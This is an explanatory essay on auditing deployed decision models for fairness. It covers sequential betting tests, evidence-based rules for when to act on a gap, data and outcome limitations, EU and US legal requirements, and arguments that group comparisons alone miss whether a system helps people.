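An agency could test its model every month instead of waiting for one large sample. But with ordinary tests at the 5% level, each on new data, a perfectly fair model has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) propose a test that stays valid no matter how often an auditor checks the results.

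They describe a gambler who suspects that a model is unfair and starts with one unit of money. Each round reveals the model's output for one person from group A and one from group B. To test false positive rates, both must be people for whom the event did not happen. Before each round, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, and afterwards

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b)]

where a is 1 if the model flagged the person from group A and 0 if it did not, and b is the same for group B. With λ = 0.5, her wealth grows by half if the model flagged only the person from group A, halves if it flagged only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

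If both groups have the same false positive rate, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the auditor's expected wealth remains at one unit whatever stake she chooses. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching 20 units to one in 20. If she reports unfairness only when her wealth reaches 20 units, she therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if she checks after every pair and never stops.

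If the model flags 30% of harmless cases in group A and 10% in group B, an auditor using a stake of 0.5 reaches 20 units after about 50 pairs on average. With rates of 12% and 10%, even an auditor who knew the best stake from the start would need about 2,900 pairs. In practice, the auditor has to learn the stake from earlier rounds, which takes longer. Continuous testing can stop early when the gap is large, but small gaps still require thousands of cases.

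The guarantee also holds if the developer updates the model or the population changes, as long as the gap stays at zero. Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating a standard test without correction sometimes stopped sooner than betting, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Making the standard test stricter with each new batch controlled false alarms when conditions were stable, but was slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, this corrected test also produced too many false alarms, while betting kept its guarantee.

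The betting test will eventually detect any lasting gap, but it may miss one that opens and then closes. Failing to reach 20 units does not show that the model is fair. The simplest version also assumes that cases are sampled at random from each group. If an agency checks some kinds of cases more often, the auditor has to know how likely each kind was to be checked and reweight the results.

Few auditors need to know whether a gap is exactly zero, so one version of the test allows a tolerance. The gambler splits her money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and wins only if the gap exceeds the tolerance. The expected waiting time then depends on how far the gap is above the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, a six-point gap takes about as long to detect as a one-point gap with no tolerance.

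Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty for outsiders who can only send cases to a model and see its answers. With their method, an auditor can also conclude that a model complies, whereas Chugg's can only detect unfairness. But when a gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes reduced the number of queries needed, but less so near the tolerance. The limits at which their audits stop are practical settings that don't give an exact guarantee on error rates.

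### When a gap should lead to action

Many organisations respond to any gap above a fixed size. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang proposed in August 2026 that the response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. They use the size of the gap, the estimated probability that it exceeds a level that matters, the width of its confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. Based on these, the organisation fixes the problem, collects more data, keeps monitoring or takes no action. How much evidence it requires depends on the cost of acting and the harm from waiting.

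In simulations, a rule based only on the size of the gap raised false alarms in 37% of cases and missed real bias in 16%. The new method reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. Its average cost was only 19% lower, probably because that cost also includes data collection and monitoring. The error rates need a clearer definition, because the results also list a missed-bias rate of 0.46% for a rule that always intervenes and so cannot miss any bias.

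Fan and Wang also applied both rules to 38 audits of standard datasets. The simple rule recommended fixing the model in 32 of them. The new rule recommended this in only eight, and recommended collecting more data in 20 of the others. They have not tested the new rule on a live system, where people may be harmed while the organisation waits for more data.

The method works worst when bias is rare. In simulations of this case, the calibrated version's losses were 54.5% higher than those of the best possible rule because it waited too long. A small group may never provide enough data for the method, and Fan and Wang accept that organisations may then need to pool data from elsewhere or act as a precaution. That seems right for bail or child protection, where a wrong decision can do serious harm before the next audit.

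### Missing data, late outcomes and closed systems

Monitoring error rates requires outcomes, which can take years to arrive. If a court replaces its model every year and tracks whether defendants are rearrested within two years, it will be using the third version by the time an auditor has results for the first. Selection rates are available immediately and can reveal a sudden change, but they don't show which decisions were wrong.

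When the gap changes after a model update, the cause may be the new model or a change in the people it is used on. An auditor can separate the two causes by running the old and new versions on the same cases, provided the agency has kept the old version and recorded which one it used for each decision. The betting test can show that some version was unfair, but not which one.

Many organisations don't record race or ethnicity. They can ask a random sample of applicants, although people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. Guessing a person's race from their name and address avoids asking, but the guesses are wrong more often for some groups, and these errors can make a disparity appear where none exists, or hide a real one.

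Vendors control much of the remaining evidence and, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues, rarely disclose their models' inputs or methods, citing trade secrets. An auditor with permission to send test cases can measure the model's outputs, but not what caseworkers do with them or what happens to applicants. The agency that buys the model has records of both, so it is better placed than the vendor to measure outcome disparities.

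### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. As published in 2024, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. The article also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and they apply several safeguards.

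Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, and to use that data to check that the system still complies. None of these articles prescribes a fairness metric, a sample size or a comparison with decisions made without the system.

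These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that amendments passed that year postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management.

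The US federal government has moved away from enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. They are now less likely to have a federal agency investigate on their behalf.

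Some states, by contrast, have adopted rules against discriminatory uses of AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and promotion. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Courts there can also consider whether an employer tested for bias. Neither state requires regular audits after deployment. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but legislators postponed it the following year.

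### Whether comparing groups is the right test

Narayanan argues that the focus on differences between groups has distracted from whether these systems work and whether anyone should use them. As far as he knows, vendors of hiring tools have never let independent researchers test whether their scores predict job performance, although they advertise their bias audits. He cites journalists who digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to a recording of a candidate and found that one video interview tool then gave it a much higher score. A tool like this could treat every group equally and still reject people for no good reason.

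A system can also be unjust to everyone it judges. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being a crime victim and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. Equal error rates would not solve that problem, nor would they help people whom a welfare agency has wrongly accused of fraud and who cannot appeal.

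Liu, Raji and colleagues make a related argument for evaluating interventions rather than predictions. A school may correctly predict that two students each have a 70% chance of dropping out, but tutoring might reduce the risk to 30% for one and do nothing for the other. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin's early warning system for dropouts that found little or no effect on students' success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that advising based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

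One proposed fairness metric for assistance such as tutoring compares groups by the share of people who receive it among those who would benefit. This is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same student would do both with and without tutoring. Suppose that in a trial, 75% of tutored students graduate, compared with 60% of the others. If tutoring never hurts anyone, it helps 15% of students. Without that assumption, it might help 25% and harm 10%. The trial also doesn't show which students benefit.

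These arguments are good reasons to measure more than group differences, but evaluations of benefit still need to compare groups. Suppose a program raises graduation rates by five points on average. It might raise them by eight points for the 80% of students in group A and lower them by seven for the 20% in group B. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the program was a success.

Narayanan gives examples of organizations making changes after bias was discovered. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and a UK police force changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. Similarly, the manufacturer of the hospital model that used cost in place of health need was able to reduce the model's bias once researchers had compared Black and white patients. An agency that runs a trial can use the same data to find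 out whether its model helps people and whether it helps some groups less, as long as it records each person's group and includes enough people from each.
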